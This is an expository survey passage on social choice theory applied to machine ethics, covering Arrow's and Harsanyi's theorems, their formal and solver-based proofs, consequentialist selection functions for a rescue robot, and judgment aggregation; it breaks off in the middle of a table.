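The most important axiom of expected utility is independence. If someone prefers lottery L to lottery M, she must also prefer a gamble that gives her L with some probability, and a third lottery N otherwise, to the same gamble with M in place of L. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone who satisfies the axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

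Harsanyi concluded that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. By the third assumption, the group's utility for a lottery depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. When a fair coin toss decides between two lotteries, each individual's utility for the toss is halfway between her utilities for the two lotteries, and the group's utility must likewise be halfway between its own two. Other probabilities give the corresponding weighted averages. A function of a list of numbers can preserve all these averages only if it is a weighted sum plus a constant.

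The theorem does not determine the weights. Preferences between lotteries fix a person's utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, so we could halve all the utilities of the four care-home residents who favour plan a without changing their preferences. The totals would then be 20 for a, 29 for b and 28 for c, and an equally weighted sum would choose b instead of a. To reach the utilitarian rule, we also need a reason to count one person's unit as equal to another's. Harsanyi's third assumption doesn't guarantee that the weights are positive. They must be positive if we make the stronger assumption that the group prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference.

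Peter Diamond challenged the second assumption in 1967. Suppose two residents need the last dose of a medicine, and the group is indifferent about which of them gets it. Independence then requires the group to be indifferent between giving the dose to the first resident and tossing a coin for it. Many people would think the toss fairer. Harsanyi held that people who decide for others must still follow the rules of rational choice under risk. But Diamond's example seems to show that fairness can give a group a good reason to prefer the toss, a reason that an individual choosing for herself does not have.

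### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn a profile of rankings into a single ranking for the group. He imposed these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- Collective rationality: the result is itself a ranking, without cycles.
- Unanimity: if everyone ranks x above y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each individual ranks x and y.
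- Non-dictatorship: no individual's ranking is always the group's ranking.

In *First-Order Logic Formalisation of Impossibility Theorems in Preference Aggregation*, Grandi and Endriss (2012) call the first two "hidden conditions" because theorists usually build them into the definition of a rule. Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three options and a finite number of individuals.

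Pairwise majority voting violates collective rationality because it can produce a cycle. The Borda count violates independence. In the care home, b has 11 points and a has 8. If the four residents who rank a over b over c moved b to the bottom, b would drop to 7 points and fall below a, although no resident would have changed their ranking of a and b. The theorem doesn't cover the utilitarian rule, which uses utilities that are comparable between people.

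Endriss's proof relies on decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if, for any x and y, the group ranks x above y whenever all the coalition's members do. By unanimity, the coalition of everyone is decisive. The main step shows that a decisive coalition of two or more people always contains a smaller decisive coalition.

Split the coalition into two parts, G and H, and consider this profile:

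| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of G | x over y over z |
| Members of H | y over z over x |
| Everyone else | z over x over y |

All members of G and H rank y above z, so the group does too. If the group ranks x above z, it agrees only with the members of G. By independence, it will then rank x above z whenever exactly the members of G do. If the group ranks z above x, it must also rank y above x to avoid a cycle, and only the members of H rank y above x. So either G or H prevails against everyone else on one pair of options.

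This power extends to all pairs. Suppose G prevails on x and z. Take two other options, v and w, and a profile in which everyone ranks v above x and z above w, while only G ranks x above z. The collective ranking places v above x and z above w by unanimity, and x above z because G does. It therefore places v above w, even though the people outside G could have ranked them either way. By independence, G also prevails on v and w in every other profile.

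We can repeat the splitting until the decisive coalition has a single member, who is a dictator. With nine residents, this takes at most eight steps.

A machine usually needs one plan, not a full ranking, but asking a rule only for a winner does not help much. Endriss also proves a theorem by Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite about rules that always choose a single winner. Their main condition, strong monotonicity, requires that a winner still win after voters change their rankings, as long as no voter moves another option above it. If there are at least three options and each can win under some combination of rankings, only dictatorships satisfy this condition.

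### Profiles as objects

Arrow's conditions are awkward to state in first-order logic because independence compares different profiles. A profile consists of several relations, and first-order logic can quantify only over individual objects. Grandi and Endriss adopt a solution from Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin, who gave each profile a name and called it a "situation". Let Ranks(i,x,y,s) mean that individual i ranks x above y in situation s, and let Group(x,y,s) mean that the group does. Independence is then a first-order sentence:

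For all x, y, s and t, if Ranks(i,x,y,s) ↔ Ranks(i,x,y,t) for every individual i, then Group(x,y,s) ↔ Group(x,y,t).

The theory also needs an axiom ensuring that there is a situation for every profile. Grandi and Endriss assume that if someone ranks x above y in one situation, there is another situation in which she has swapped the two and nothing else has changed. With finitely many people and options, repeated swaps can turn any profile into any other.

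In this form, Arrow's theorem is the statement that the theory has no finite models. It does have infinite ones. In an infinite group, a decisive coalition can keep shrinking without ever reaching a single person, and Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that some rules for such groups meet all of Arrow's conditions. The theory is therefore consistent, although no rule for a real group satisfies it.

The problem cannot be solved by adding an axiom that the number of individuals is finite, because no first-order sentence can express this. Suppose a sentence F were true in all finite groups and no others, and were put in a list with the sentences "there are at least two individuals", "there are at least three individuals", and so on without end. Any derivation uses only finitely many sentences from the list, and these are all true in any large enough finite group, so no derivation can reach a contradiction.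 By Gödel's completeness theorem, the whole list must have a model. That model would be finite, because F is true in it, yet have more members than any finite number, which is impossible.

One remedy is to fix the number of individuals. If we add axioms that there are exactly nine residents and at least three plans, the theory becomes inconsistent, so a derivation of the contradiction must exist, but it can be hard to find. Kerber, Lange and Rowat (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning*, report that when Grandi and Endriss tried an automatic first-order prover, it failed on all but the smallest cases.

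Amartya Sen's theorem on individual rights avoids this difficulty. It shows that unanimity conflicts with giving two people each the final say over one pair of options. Suppose the first person ranks v above w, the second ranks x above y, and each has the final say over the pair they ranked. If everyone also ranks w above x and y above v, the group's ranking must run from v to w to x to y and back to v. The argument involves only two people and four options, however large the group is, so first-order logic can express and prove the theorem in full.

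Another remedy is to state Arrow's theorem in arithmetic. In *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics*, Eastaugh (2024) represents finite sets by code numbers, which turns the theorem into a first-order sentence about natural numbers that a weak theory of arithmetic can prove. He also shows why using infinite groups is not a practical way to avoid the theorem. He constructs an infinite society that a program can describe completely, but for which no program can compute a non-dictatorial rule that meets Arrow's other conditions.

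### Proof by exhaustion

For two people and three options, a computer can prove Arrow's theorem almost by itself. Each person has six possible rankings, so there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, called profiles. A candidate rule assigns one of six group rankings to each profile, which makes 6³⁶, or about 10²⁸, candidates. That is too many for any computer to check one by one, so in 2009 Tang and Lin gave the problem to a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a list of true-or-false conditions together. A typical unknown is whether the group ranks b above c in a particular profile. With a fixed number of people and options, "for all" becomes a long "and", "there is" becomes a long "or", and Arrow's conditions become 106,354 clauses. The solver can exclude vast numbers of candidates whenever it finds that a few assignments conflict. Kerber and colleagues report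 that it took less than a second to show that no rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions.

Tang and Lin used induction to extend this result to larger groups and longer lists of options. If some rule met Arrow's conditions for ten options, we could use it to rank just three. We would add the other seven to each person's ranking, apply the rule, and ignore those seven in the result. By independence, it doesn't matter how we add them. The reduced rule would still satisfy unanimity, and Grandi and Endriss show that if it had a dictator, so would the original. A rule that met the conditions for ten options would therefore yield one for three. Tang and Lin proved a similar lemma that reduces any finite group to two people, and the solver had already excluded that case. One possible criticism, Endriss notes, is that these two lemmas, proved by hand, are not much simpler than an ordinary proof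 of the whole theorem.

Solvers are more useful for discovering results that nobody has proved. When Tang and Lin required only independence, 94 rules qualified. Six each return a fixed ranking, two are dictatorships, and two reverse one person's ranking. Each of the others can produce only two group rankings, which differ only in the order of one pair. For example, one rule always puts a first, and ranks b above c unless both people prefer c. Tang and Lin examined this list and found a new theorem that implies Arrow's.

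In 2011, Christian Geist and Endriss applied the method to the related problem of ranking sets of outcomes, given a ranking of the individual outcomes. A robot might face this problem if it knew an action would lead to one of several outcomes but had no probabilities for them. They encoded 20 axioms from the literature, searched about a million combinations in roughly a day, and found 84 impossibility theorems. One showed that a published characterisation of a rule relied on four axioms that contradict each other. The contradiction is short enough to follow by hand, using four outcomes numbered from 1 (the best) to 4 (the worst).

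1. One axiom prefers a middling outcome for certain to a choice between a better and a worse one, so {2} is better than {1,3}.
2. Another requires that adding the same outcome to two sets never reverse their order, so {2,4} is at least as good as {1,3,4}.
3. A third states that adding a better outcome to a single outcome improves it, so {3,4} is better than {4}. Adding 1 to both makes {1,3,4} at least as good as {1,4}.
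4. The last states that replacing the better outcome in a pair with an even better one improves the pair, so {1,4} is better than {2,4}.

By steps 2 and 3, {2,4} is at least as good as {1,4}, which contradicts step 4. All four axioms look sensible, and the economists who published them in 2000 believed they had characterised a rule. Anyone who specifies a machine's decision rule by its properties alone also risks choosing properties that no rule can satisfy.

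### Other logics for the same conditions

Troquard, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2011), in *Reasoning about Social Choice Functions*, developed a modal logic with operators for what voters can bring about by changing the rankings they report. The user must fix the voters and options in advance, but the logic is then decidable, its axioms are complete, and it has a formula for every rule that chooses a single winner. That formula may be very long. Nine residents can rank three plans in 6⁹ = 10,077,696 ways, so a formula that listed the winner for each combination would need more than ten million clauses.

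Troquard and colleagues apply their logic to strategy-proofness, the property that no voter can ever gain by misreporting her preferences. In their example, x holds a post and keeps it unless both voters rank the same rival first. The first voter ranks y over x over z, and the second ranks z over y over x. If both are honest, x stays. If the second voter pretends that y is her favourite, y wins, which she prefers to x, so the rule is not strategy-proof. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule always picks a single winner from at least three options, and each of them can win, then it is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship.

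Higher-order logic can state that a group is finite, so it can express Arrow's theorem in full. Tobias Nipkow used Isabelle, a proof assistant for this logic, to verify two of John Geanakoplos's proofs of the theorem. Each proof took Geanakoplos about a page, and Nipkow's versions took 350 and 300 lines. Kerber and colleagues recount that Nipkow could not formalise one of the draft proofs until Geanakoplos supplied two missing pieces. Isabelle checked each step, but Nipkow had to supply the line of argument.

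Formal proofs can be much longer than this. *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem* (Yamamoto, 2023) derives the theorem in second-order logic without decisive coalitions. People may rank options as equal, so in the smallest case, with two people and three options, each person has 13 possible rankings and there are 169 profiles. The derivation for this case has 2,313 lines.

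May's three conditions and Arrow's conditions concern a fixed group of voters, but reinforcement combines two groups. In *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover*, Holliday, Norman and Pacuit (2021) wanted to study conditions that involve adding or removing voters and options. They used the proof assistant Lean, in which a voting rule can be a function that takes any sets of voters and options. Their definition of a Condorcet winner is close to the one given earlier, but it works for groups of every size because counting can be expressed in Lean.

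One example is a proof that an option x is the Condorcet winner if more than half of the voters rank it first. For any other option z, everyone who ranks x first ranks x above z, and nobody who ranks z above x ranks x first. The voters who prefer x to z therefore outnumber those who prefer z to x. Lean proves both facts automatically, and the whole proof takes six lines.

Holliday and colleagues have good practical reason for such care. They list several published claims about voting that turned out to be false, including Arrow's original statement of his theorem for more than three candidates.

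### How language limits the choice of axioms

Economists usually compare axioms by how reasonable and how strong they are. Marc Pauly proposed in 2008 that we should also compare the languages needed to express them. Endriss and Schmidtlein report his view that we should generally prefer axioms that we can express in simple languages. Once we fix a language, we can ask which sets of rules its axioms can pick out, and sometimes prove that they cannot pick out a particular set.

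For example, a language whose axioms describe one profile at a time can express unanimity, which only relates the ballots in a profile to the result for that profile, but it cannot express non-dictatorship. Two possible rules for the care home show why. The first chooses resident 1's favourite plan if resident 3 ranks plan a first, and resident 2's favourite otherwise. The second swaps the roles of residents 1 and 2. Neither rule has a dictator, but on every profile one of them agrees with the rule that always follows resident 1. Any single-profile axiom that both rules satisfy is therefore true of that dictatorship as well.

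Endriss regards axioms that compare profiles as more complex than those that don't, and suggests that simpler axioms are less contestable. Independence of irrelevant alternatives seems to fit this view, since it compares profiles and many people reject it once they see what it excludes. But non-dictatorship also concerns more than one profile, and hardly anyone contests it.

An earlier paper, *Axiomatizing collective judgment sets in a minimal logical language* (Pauly, 2007), studies group decisions on whether statements are true. It adds one operator to propositional logic, for "the group accepts that". Even this language can distinguish some procedures. If a group accepts only what all its members accept, and it accepts both p and q, then it also accepts "p and q". Majority voting can break this law. Suppose one of three residents accepts both statements, another accepts only p, and the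 third accepts only q. Each statement has a majority, but "p and q" has one supporter. A dictatorship obeys the law, but it differs from consensus because a dictator with an opinion on everything always accepts either p or its negation. The language cannot express who the dictator is, because it has no names for individuals.

Solvers have a similar limit. The first-order language that Geist and Endriss used for ranking sets could not express neutrality. According to Kerber and colleagues, Felix Brandt and Geist (2016) avoided this problem by stating their axioms in higher-order logic and then translating small cases into propositional logic. This let them include neutrality, but it required exponentially many new variables, which restricted the size of the cases they could check.

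## Which social choice properties do formalised ethical principles have?

A voting rule is a function that takes a profile and returns a winner. We can also write an ethical principle as a function, one that takes the plans available to a machine and returns those it permits. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (Limarga, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines five principles this way and reports which of fifteen properties each one has. Seven of the properties come from social choice theory, and as far as the researchers know, nobody in machine ethics had adapted them this way before.

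They object that most earlier work formalises principles by intuition alone, which leaves no way to check a formula against the idea it should express. A list of properties could provide that check and help a designer choose between principles. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, from the same year, also raises the question of what properties a machine ethics system should have, and expresses doubt that collecting values from the people concerned is enough to guarantee a correct system.

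### The situation calculus

Limarga and colleagues describe plans in Raymond Reiter's later version of the situation calculus, a logic of action and change that John McCarthy introduced in the 1960s. In Reiter's version, a situation is a history of actions. The initial situation is s₀, and do(a,s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. A "fluent" is a fact that actions can change, such as Inside(x,s), which means that person x is inside the building in situation s.

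One axiom for each action states when the action is possible. One axiom for each fluent, the "successor state axiom", has this form:

F is true after action a if and only if a makes F true, or F was already true and a does not make it false.

For example, if a robot can evacuate a building and nobody goes back in, then

Inside(x, do(a,s)) ↔ Inside(x,s) and a ≠ evacuate.

This axiom also entails that telephoning the fire department does not change anyone's location, so the programmer does not have to list everything a telephone call leaves unchanged.

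The *state* of a situation is the set of fluents that are true in it. Two plans that perform the same actions in a different order lead to different situations but possibly the same state.

### Five selection functions

Each principle is a selection function E, which takes a set X of available plans and returns the set E(X) of permitted ones. All the plans in X are possible to carry out and reach a goal that the researchers assume to be acceptable. Two of the principles use a function called "goodness", which gives each state a number:

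- Utilitarianism permits a plan if no available plan ends in a state with greater goodness.
- Hedonism permits a plan if it ends in a state with greater goodness than the initial state.

The name "hedonism" is unusual here, since philosophers normally use it for the view that pleasure is the only good. The other three principles need no numbers. The programmer marks certain sentences as harmful, without degrees of harm:

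- No new harm forbids a plan if, at its end, some harm is true that was not true at the start.
- Remove harm forbids a plan if some harm from the start is still true at its end.
- Harm avoidance forbids a plan if any harm is true at its end.

All three make an exception for unavoidable harms, which are those that are true at the end of every available plan. In symbols, harm avoidance permits a plan π in X if and only if, for every harmful sentence φ,

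state(π) ⊬ φ, or state(π′) ⊢ φ for every π′ in X,

where ⊢ means "entails" and ⊬ means "does not entail". The other two formulas are the same except that one covers only harms that were absent at the start and the other only harms that were present. Harm avoidance therefore permits exactly those plans that both of the others permit.

### The burning building

In the running example, a fire has started on the top floor of a building full of employees. A robot can extinguish the fire, evacuate the employees or call the fire department. The employees will be injured unless it evacuates them immediately, and the building suffers more damage the longer the fire burns. If the robot takes each action at most once, it has 15 plans, five starting with each action.

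If goodness is the number of uninjured employees, utilitarianism permits the five plans that begin with evacuation. When Limarga and colleagues add a value for saving the building, it permits evacuating and extinguishing the fire in either order, with or without a call to the fire department afterwards. Their numbers therefore make a plan that lets people get hurt exactly as good as one that does not. They ask when it could be acceptable to let someone be injured to prevent severe structural damage, and try putting safety first instead, so that the robot applies utilitarianism with the safety value and then with the damage value to the plans that remain. This leaves only evacuating and then extinguishing, with or without a call at the end.

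Hedonism permits no plan in any of these versions. When goodness is measured only by safety, this is because nobody is injured at the start, so no plan can end with more uninjured people. The principle compares the end of a plan with the moment before the robot acts, so preventing injuries that would otherwise have happened does not count in a plan's favour. For emergencies, it would be better to compare each plan with one in which the robot stands by and the fire spreads.

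The verdicts of the other principles depend on which harms the programmer lists:

| Harms listed | No new harm permits | Remove harm permits | Harm avoidance permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | Plans that begin with evacuation | All plans | Plans that begin with evacuation |
| Fire damage | All plans | Plans that begin with extinguishing | Plans that begin with extinguishing |
| Both | Plans that begin with evacuation | Plans that begin with extinguishing | None |

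In these results, injury counts as a new harm, and the fire counts as an existing harm that the robot can remove only by extinguishing it at once. When the programmer lists both, the robot can avoid either harm, but no plan avoids both, because each requires the robot to act on it first. Harm avoidance therefore permits no plan, which leaves the robot without instructions.

The table also shows that the "no new harm" formula is broader than the idea behind it. Limarga and colleagues describe the principle as forbidding an agent from being directly or actively responsible for harm. But the formula also forbids the robot from calling the fire department first, even though the fire, not the robot, then injures the employees. It distinguishes harms by whether they existed at the start, not by whether the agent caused them or failed to prevent them.

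### Properties from ethics

Eight of the fifteen properties come from the philosophical literature.

| Property | Requirement | Principles that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential equivalence | Available plans that end in the same state get the same verdict | All five |
| Maximal welfare | No available plan has greater goodness than a permitted one | Utilitarianism |
| Aggregationism | If a plan is permitted, so is every available plan with at least as much goodness | Utilitarianism, hedonism |
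| Independence | A plan permitted in one set is permitted in every set that contains it | Hedonism |
| Beneficence | A permitted plan increases goodness | Hedonism |
| Positive responsibility | Available plans that make the same facts newly true get the same verdict | No new harm |
| Negative responsibility | Available plans that leave the same old facts true get the same verdict | Remove harm |
| Harmlessness | If a plan is permitted, so is every available plan that ends with no further harms | The three harm principles |

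Harm avoidance, the strictest of the harm principles, has neither kind of responsibility because its verdict depends on both new and old facts. Two plans can make the same facts newly true while only one of them removes an existing harm.

The result for positive responsibility holds if every harm is a single fluent, but the definition lets the programmer mark any sentence as harmful. Suppose gas is leaking in a kitchen, and the only harmful sentence is "gas is leaking and a candle is lit". One plan stops the leak and lights a candle, while another just lights the candle. Both plans add only one new fact, that the candle is lit, but the "no new harm" principle permits the first plan and forbids the second. The principle therefore lacks the property for compound harms like this one.

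### Properties from social choice theory

The other seven properties come from Lindström's *A Semantic Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2022). Lindström borrowed most of them from the theory of choice and preference, and used selection functions to give meaning to non-monotonic logics. A selection function picks out the most plausible states in which the premises are true, and a conclusion follows if it is true in all of those states.

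In the table, Y ⊆ X means that every plan in Y is also in X, X ∩ Y is the set of plans in both, and ∅ is the empty set.

| Property | In words | Formula | Principles that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency preservation | If there are any plans, at least one is permitted | If X ≠ ∅, then E(X) ≠ ∅ | Utilitarianism |
| Iteration | Applying the principle again changes nothing | E(E(X)) = E(X) | All five |
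| Cut | Removing forbidden plans never makes a permitted plan forbidden | If E(X) ⊆ Y ⊆ X, then E(X) ⊆ E(Y) | All five |
| Aizerman | Removing forbidden plans never makes another forbidden plan permitted | If E(X) ⊆ Y ⊆ X, then E(Y) ⊆ E(X) | Utilitarianism, hedonism |
| Chernoff | Removing any plans never makes a remaining permitted plan forbidden | If Y ⊆ X, then E(X) ∩ Y ⊆ E(Y) | All five |
| Sen | If some plan is permitted in both X and Y, every plan permitted in their overlap is too | If E(X) ∩ E(Y) ≠ ∅, then E(X ∩ Y) ⊆ E(X) ∩ E(Y) | All five |
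| Arrow | If some permitted plan remains after others are removed, the permitted plans are exactly those that were permitted before and remain | If Y ⊆ X and E(X) ∩ Y ≠ ∅, then E(X) ∩ Y = E(Y) | All five |

The theorem omits hedonism's six social choice properties, but the paper's table of results correctly includes them. Hedonism compares every plan with the same fixed threshold, so adding or removing other plans cannot change whether a given plan passes.

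Some rows of the table follow from others. Lindström shows that the Arrow property is equivalent to Chernoff and Sen together, that Chernoff implies Cut, and that Cut implies Iteration. All five principles satisfy Arrow, which implies the other properties they share, and they differ in this table only in consistency preservation and Aizerman.

The Arrow property concerns what happens when options are removed, and it doesn't involve profiles. It is different from the independence condition in Arrow's theorem, which compares different profiles over a fixed set of options. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and utilitarianism can satisfy all seven properties.

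Voting rules often don't satisfy these properties. If we hold the rankings of the nine care-home residents fixed, instant-runoff voting is also a selection function on plans. It chooses c from all three plans, but if we remove a, which it had rejected, it chooses b over c by six votes to three. It therefore fails Cut, and so also Chernoff and Arrow. Removing a rejected plan cannot change the utilitarian rule's choice as long as the utilities stay the same, because the totals of the other plans don't change.

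### Why the harm principles fail Aizerman

Suppose a care robot must bring medicine to a patient and can reach him through either of two bedrooms. Either route wakes the resident who sleeps there, and the programmer has marked each waking as a harm. The principle "no new harm" forbids both routes, because the robot could spare each resident by going through the other bedroom. If somebody locks the first bedroom, the harm to the second resident becomes unavoidable, and the principle permits the remaining route.

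In symbols, E({π₁, π₂}) = ∅ but E({π₂}) = {π₂}. Removing a forbidden plan makes another forbidden plan permitted, which violates the Aizerman property. The same happens in the burning building example with harm avoidance, which forbids all 15 plans when both harms count. If the robot cannot evacuate anyone until it has done something else, however, injuries become unavoidable and the robot may extinguish the fire first.

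Limarga and colleagues explain the Aizerman failure by noting that a larger set may contain harm-reducing plans that a smaller one lacks. This cannot be the reason, because Aizerman applies only when the smaller set keeps every permitted plan. The Arrow property gives a better explanation. If the larger set has a permitted plan and we remove only forbidden ones, Arrow requires the set of permitted plans to stay the same. A principle with the Arrow property can therefore fail Aizerman only when it permits nothing in the larger set, as in both examples.

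This failure matters in practice because a robot that follows harm avoidance does nothing when it has two imperfect plans, but acts when it loses one of them. Limarga and colleagues regard consistency preservation as less compelling in ethics than in social choice, since every option in a dilemma may violate the principle. That is reasonable for moral judgement, but the robot with the medicine still has to act. A designer could let it fall back on the plans with the fewest avoidable harms, but that would require counting or weighing harms, which these principles were meant to avoid.

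### Which properties determine a principle?

Limarga and colleagues say they do not yet have a representation result, which would show that a set of properties identifies a particular principle. They therefore call the properties "distinguishing" rather than characteristic. For utilitarianism, the distinguishing properties are consequential equivalence, maximal welfare and aggregationism.

These three properties are not enough, because a principle that always forbids everything satisfies them all. Each one only restricts what else must be true if some plan is permitted. Such a principle satisfies fourteen of the fifteen properties, failing only consistency preservation, while utilitarianism and hedonism satisfy ten each and the harm principles seven or eight. The number of properties a principle satisfies therefore does not measure its merit.

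The paper does not state a representation result for utilitarianism, but one is easy to derive. For a fixed goodness function and a finite set of plans, consistency preservation, maximal welfare and aggregationism completely determine the utilitarian selection function. Consistency preservation guarantees that at least one plan is permitted, and maximal welfare requires every permitted plan to have the greatest goodness available. Aggregationism then requires all plans with that goodness to be permitted. Consequential equivalence is redundant, because plans that end in the same state have the same goodness.

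### A test of impartiality

This result holds for any goodness function, however biased it is towards particular people. Suppose the robot in the burning building has time to lead out either the manager or eight cleaners. Let the goodness of a state be 1 if the manager is uninjured and 0 otherwise. The utilitarian selection function then permits only rescuing the manager. It still satisfies all ten properties listed for utilitarianism, since the proofs require only that each state has a number and that the selection function picks the plans with the highest number.

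Limarga and colleagues do not run this test, and one of their remarks conflicts with its result. Following John Stuart Mill, they list impartiality among the defining features of utilitarianism, but they omit it from their properties because, they argue, consequential equivalence implies it. They reason that impartiality requires a verdict to depend on the outcome and not on who is affected. But who is affected is part of the outcome. A state in which the manager is injured differs from one in which a cleaner is, so consequential equivalence allows a principle to treat the two states differently.

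The social choice properties do not rule out unethical rankings either. Lindström proves that a selection function satisfying consistency preservation and Arrow always chooses the top of some ranking, but that ranking can be any ranking. A machine that ranked states higher the more people were injured in them would satisfy both properties.

The formula for aggregationism does not exclude the manager's function. Limarga and colleagues introduce aggregationism as the view that general welfare is the sum of individual welfare, and add that the welfare of two people is always better than that of one. But their formula contains no individuals and no sum. It requires only that a plan be permitted if it has at least as much goodness as another permitted plan, and under the manager's function the cleaners' welfare has no effect on goodness. The function in the original example, which counts uninjured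 employees, is impartial, but none of the properties requires the programmer to choose it.

To repair this, the theory would have to name the people and give each of them a utility in each state. Fluents such as Injured(x,s) already have a place for a person, so the situation calculus can do this. The theory would then need an axiom of anonymity:

If two states differ only in which person has which utility, they have the same goodness.

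The manager's function violates this axiom because swapping an injured manager with an uninjured cleaner changes the function's value. The axiom should apply to goodness and not directly to the permitted plans, since the plan that would produce the swapped state may not be available.

Anonymity alone would allow the machine to prefer more injuries to fewer. If we add the principle that a state is better when it is better for someone and worse for nobody, we can derive that the robot should rescue the cleaners. Saving only the manager is as good as saving only one cleaner, by anonymity, and saving all eight cleaners is better than saving one, by the added principle. This argument uses no sums, and other impartial rules, such as one that gives priority to whoever is worst off, lead to the same conclusion. To express the utilitarian rule itself, the theory also needs an axiom that goodness is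 the sum of the individual utilities, and anonymity then follows from that axiom.

### Checking one decision or the whole rule

To check maximal welfare in a particular case, an inspector needs only the available plans, their goodness and the machine's verdict. She cannot check Chernoff this way, because it concerns what the machine would have permitted with fewer plans available. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) classifies axioms by whether they depend on a decision's input, its rule or the outcome that the rule produces. In its terms, maximal welfare would be a "blackbox" axiom, which depends only on the input and the outcome, and Chernoff a "procedural" one, which depends on the rule.

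Some axioms mix blackbox and procedural parts, and Abramowitz and Mattei prove that such an axiom can determine the outcome for every input and still be violated by a rule that produces those outcomes. Suppose there are two possible inputs, p and q. An axiom allows outcome y for p only if it comes from a rule that always chooses y, and outcome z for q only if it comes from a rule that always chooses z. Since the axiom determines the outcome for each input, a programmer could write a rule that chooses y for p and z for q. But this rule is neither of the two constant rules, so every decision it makes violates the axiom. This problem cannot arise if an axiom that determines every outcome is purely blackbox or purely procedural.

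### Unknown outcomes

All five selection functions assume that the machine knows the state in which each plan will end. An earlier poster by the same five researchers, *Epistemic Reasoning for Machine Ethics with Situation Calculus* (Pagnucco, Rajaratnam, Limarga and colleagues, 2021), does not make this assumption. It describes a car that cannot stop for a pedestrian in front of it but can swerve into a side road where two people are crossing. The car does not know about these two people unless it first uses a sensor. The poster adds a relation K(s′,s), which means that in situation s the machine regards s′ as a situation it might be in. Sensing can rule out some of these alternatives before the car chooses. In the 2024 framework, sensing would have no purpose because the theory already contains the two people in the side road.

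Limarga and colleagues leave open whether their results still hold when the theory includes uncertainty. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) approaches uncertainty differently, with a planning algorithm that considers several moral theories at once. It uses Sven Ove Hansson's hypothetical retrospection, a procedure for checking, for each possible outcome of a choice, whether the agent could still defend having made that choice. The test case is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

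## What happens when people vote on moral principles instead of outcomes?

In the burning building example, each selection function applies a principle a programmer has chosen. The people who live with a machine could choose its principles instead, by voting on them and on whether a plan satisfies them. The machine could then cite reasons the group had approved, which a vote between plans does not provide. Judgment aggregation, a branch of social choice theory, studies such votes. Each person accepts or rejects several logically connected sentences, and a procedure combines their answers into one set for the group.

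### The discursive dilemma

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla sit on a committee that decides what a care robot may do. They agree that a plan is permitted exactly when it is safe and the resident has consented, but they disagree about whether tonight's plan meets these conditions.

| | Safe? | Consented to? | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
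| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers break the rule that all three accept. This is called the discursive dilemma. Endriss recounts that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager observed the same pattern in real court cases. For example, three judges may have to decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant breached it, and legal doctrine requires both for a verdict against the defendant.

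*Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (2018) calls the sentences "issues" and the rule that connects them an "integrity constraint", which restricts the answers that individuals and the group may give.

Any two of the committee's three majority answers are compatible, but all three together are contradictory. If every contradictory set of answers included two that conflicted with each other, majority voting with an odd number of voters would always produce consistent answers, because any two majorities share at least one voter, whose own answers are consistent. A majority cycle, such as "a over b, b over c, c over a", is also contradictory only when all three parts are combined, which is one of the links between judgment aggregation and Arrow's theorem.

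### List and Pettit's theorem

In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem is not confined to majority voting. Their theorem concerns procedures with these properties:

- Universal domain: the procedure gives a result for every combination of complete and consistent individual answers.
- Collective rationality: the group's answers are always complete and consistent too.
- Anonymity: as in May's theorem, it makes no difference who gave which answers.
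- Neutrality: if exactly the same people accept two sentences, the group accepts both or neither.
- Independence: whether the group accepts a sentence depends only on who accepts that sentence.

No procedure for two or more people has all five properties if the sentences include p, q and "p and q". *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) points out that universal domain is implicit in the definition of a procedure, so it is easy to overlook.

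The committee's answers are enough to prove the theorem for three people. Anonymity, neutrality and independence imply that whether the group accepts a sentence depends only on how many people accept it. Two people accept "safe", two accept "consented to" and two accept "not permitted", so the group must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the group accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "not safe", "not consented to" and "permitted", which is also inconsistent.

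The same argument works for any larger odd number. Among nine people, four could accept both conditions, one only safety, one only consent, and three neither, so each of the three sentences has five supporters. With an even number, half the group can accept p and half can reject it, so the group must accept both p and its negation, or neither.

Neutrality and independence seem the easiest properties to give up. They require a voting rule to treat each sentence as a separate question, but the committee's sentences are connected, and a rule could reasonably treat a conclusion differently from the reasons for it.

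### Three ways to restore consistency

The *premise-based procedure* takes a majority vote on each condition and derives the conclusion from the results. The committee accepts that the plan is safe and that the resident has consented, so the robot may carry it out, although two of the three members think it should not.

With more conditions, this procedure can permit a plan that every member rejects. Suppose the plan must also be legal, and each of the three members thinks it fails a different one of the three conditions. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, so the procedure permits the plan. The procedure also gives people a reason to misreport their views. If Ben only wants to stop the plan, he can deny that it is safe, and safety then loses by two votes to one. Endriss also notes that there is no obvious criterion for deciding which sentences count as premises.

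The *conclusion-based procedure* takes a majority vote only on whether the plan is permitted, so the robot may not carry it out. This respects the majority's verdict but discards the group's answers about the conditions. The robot could not tell the resident whether the committee thought the plan was unsafe or thought he had not consented, so nobody would know whether to change the plan or ask him again. Providing such explanations was one of the main reasons for using logic.

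The *distance-based procedure* looks for the complete and consistent set of answers that is nearest to the members' own. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of sentences on which two sets of answers differ. Only four sets are consistent with the committee's rule:

| Group's answers | Distance from Ann | From Ben | From Carla | Total |
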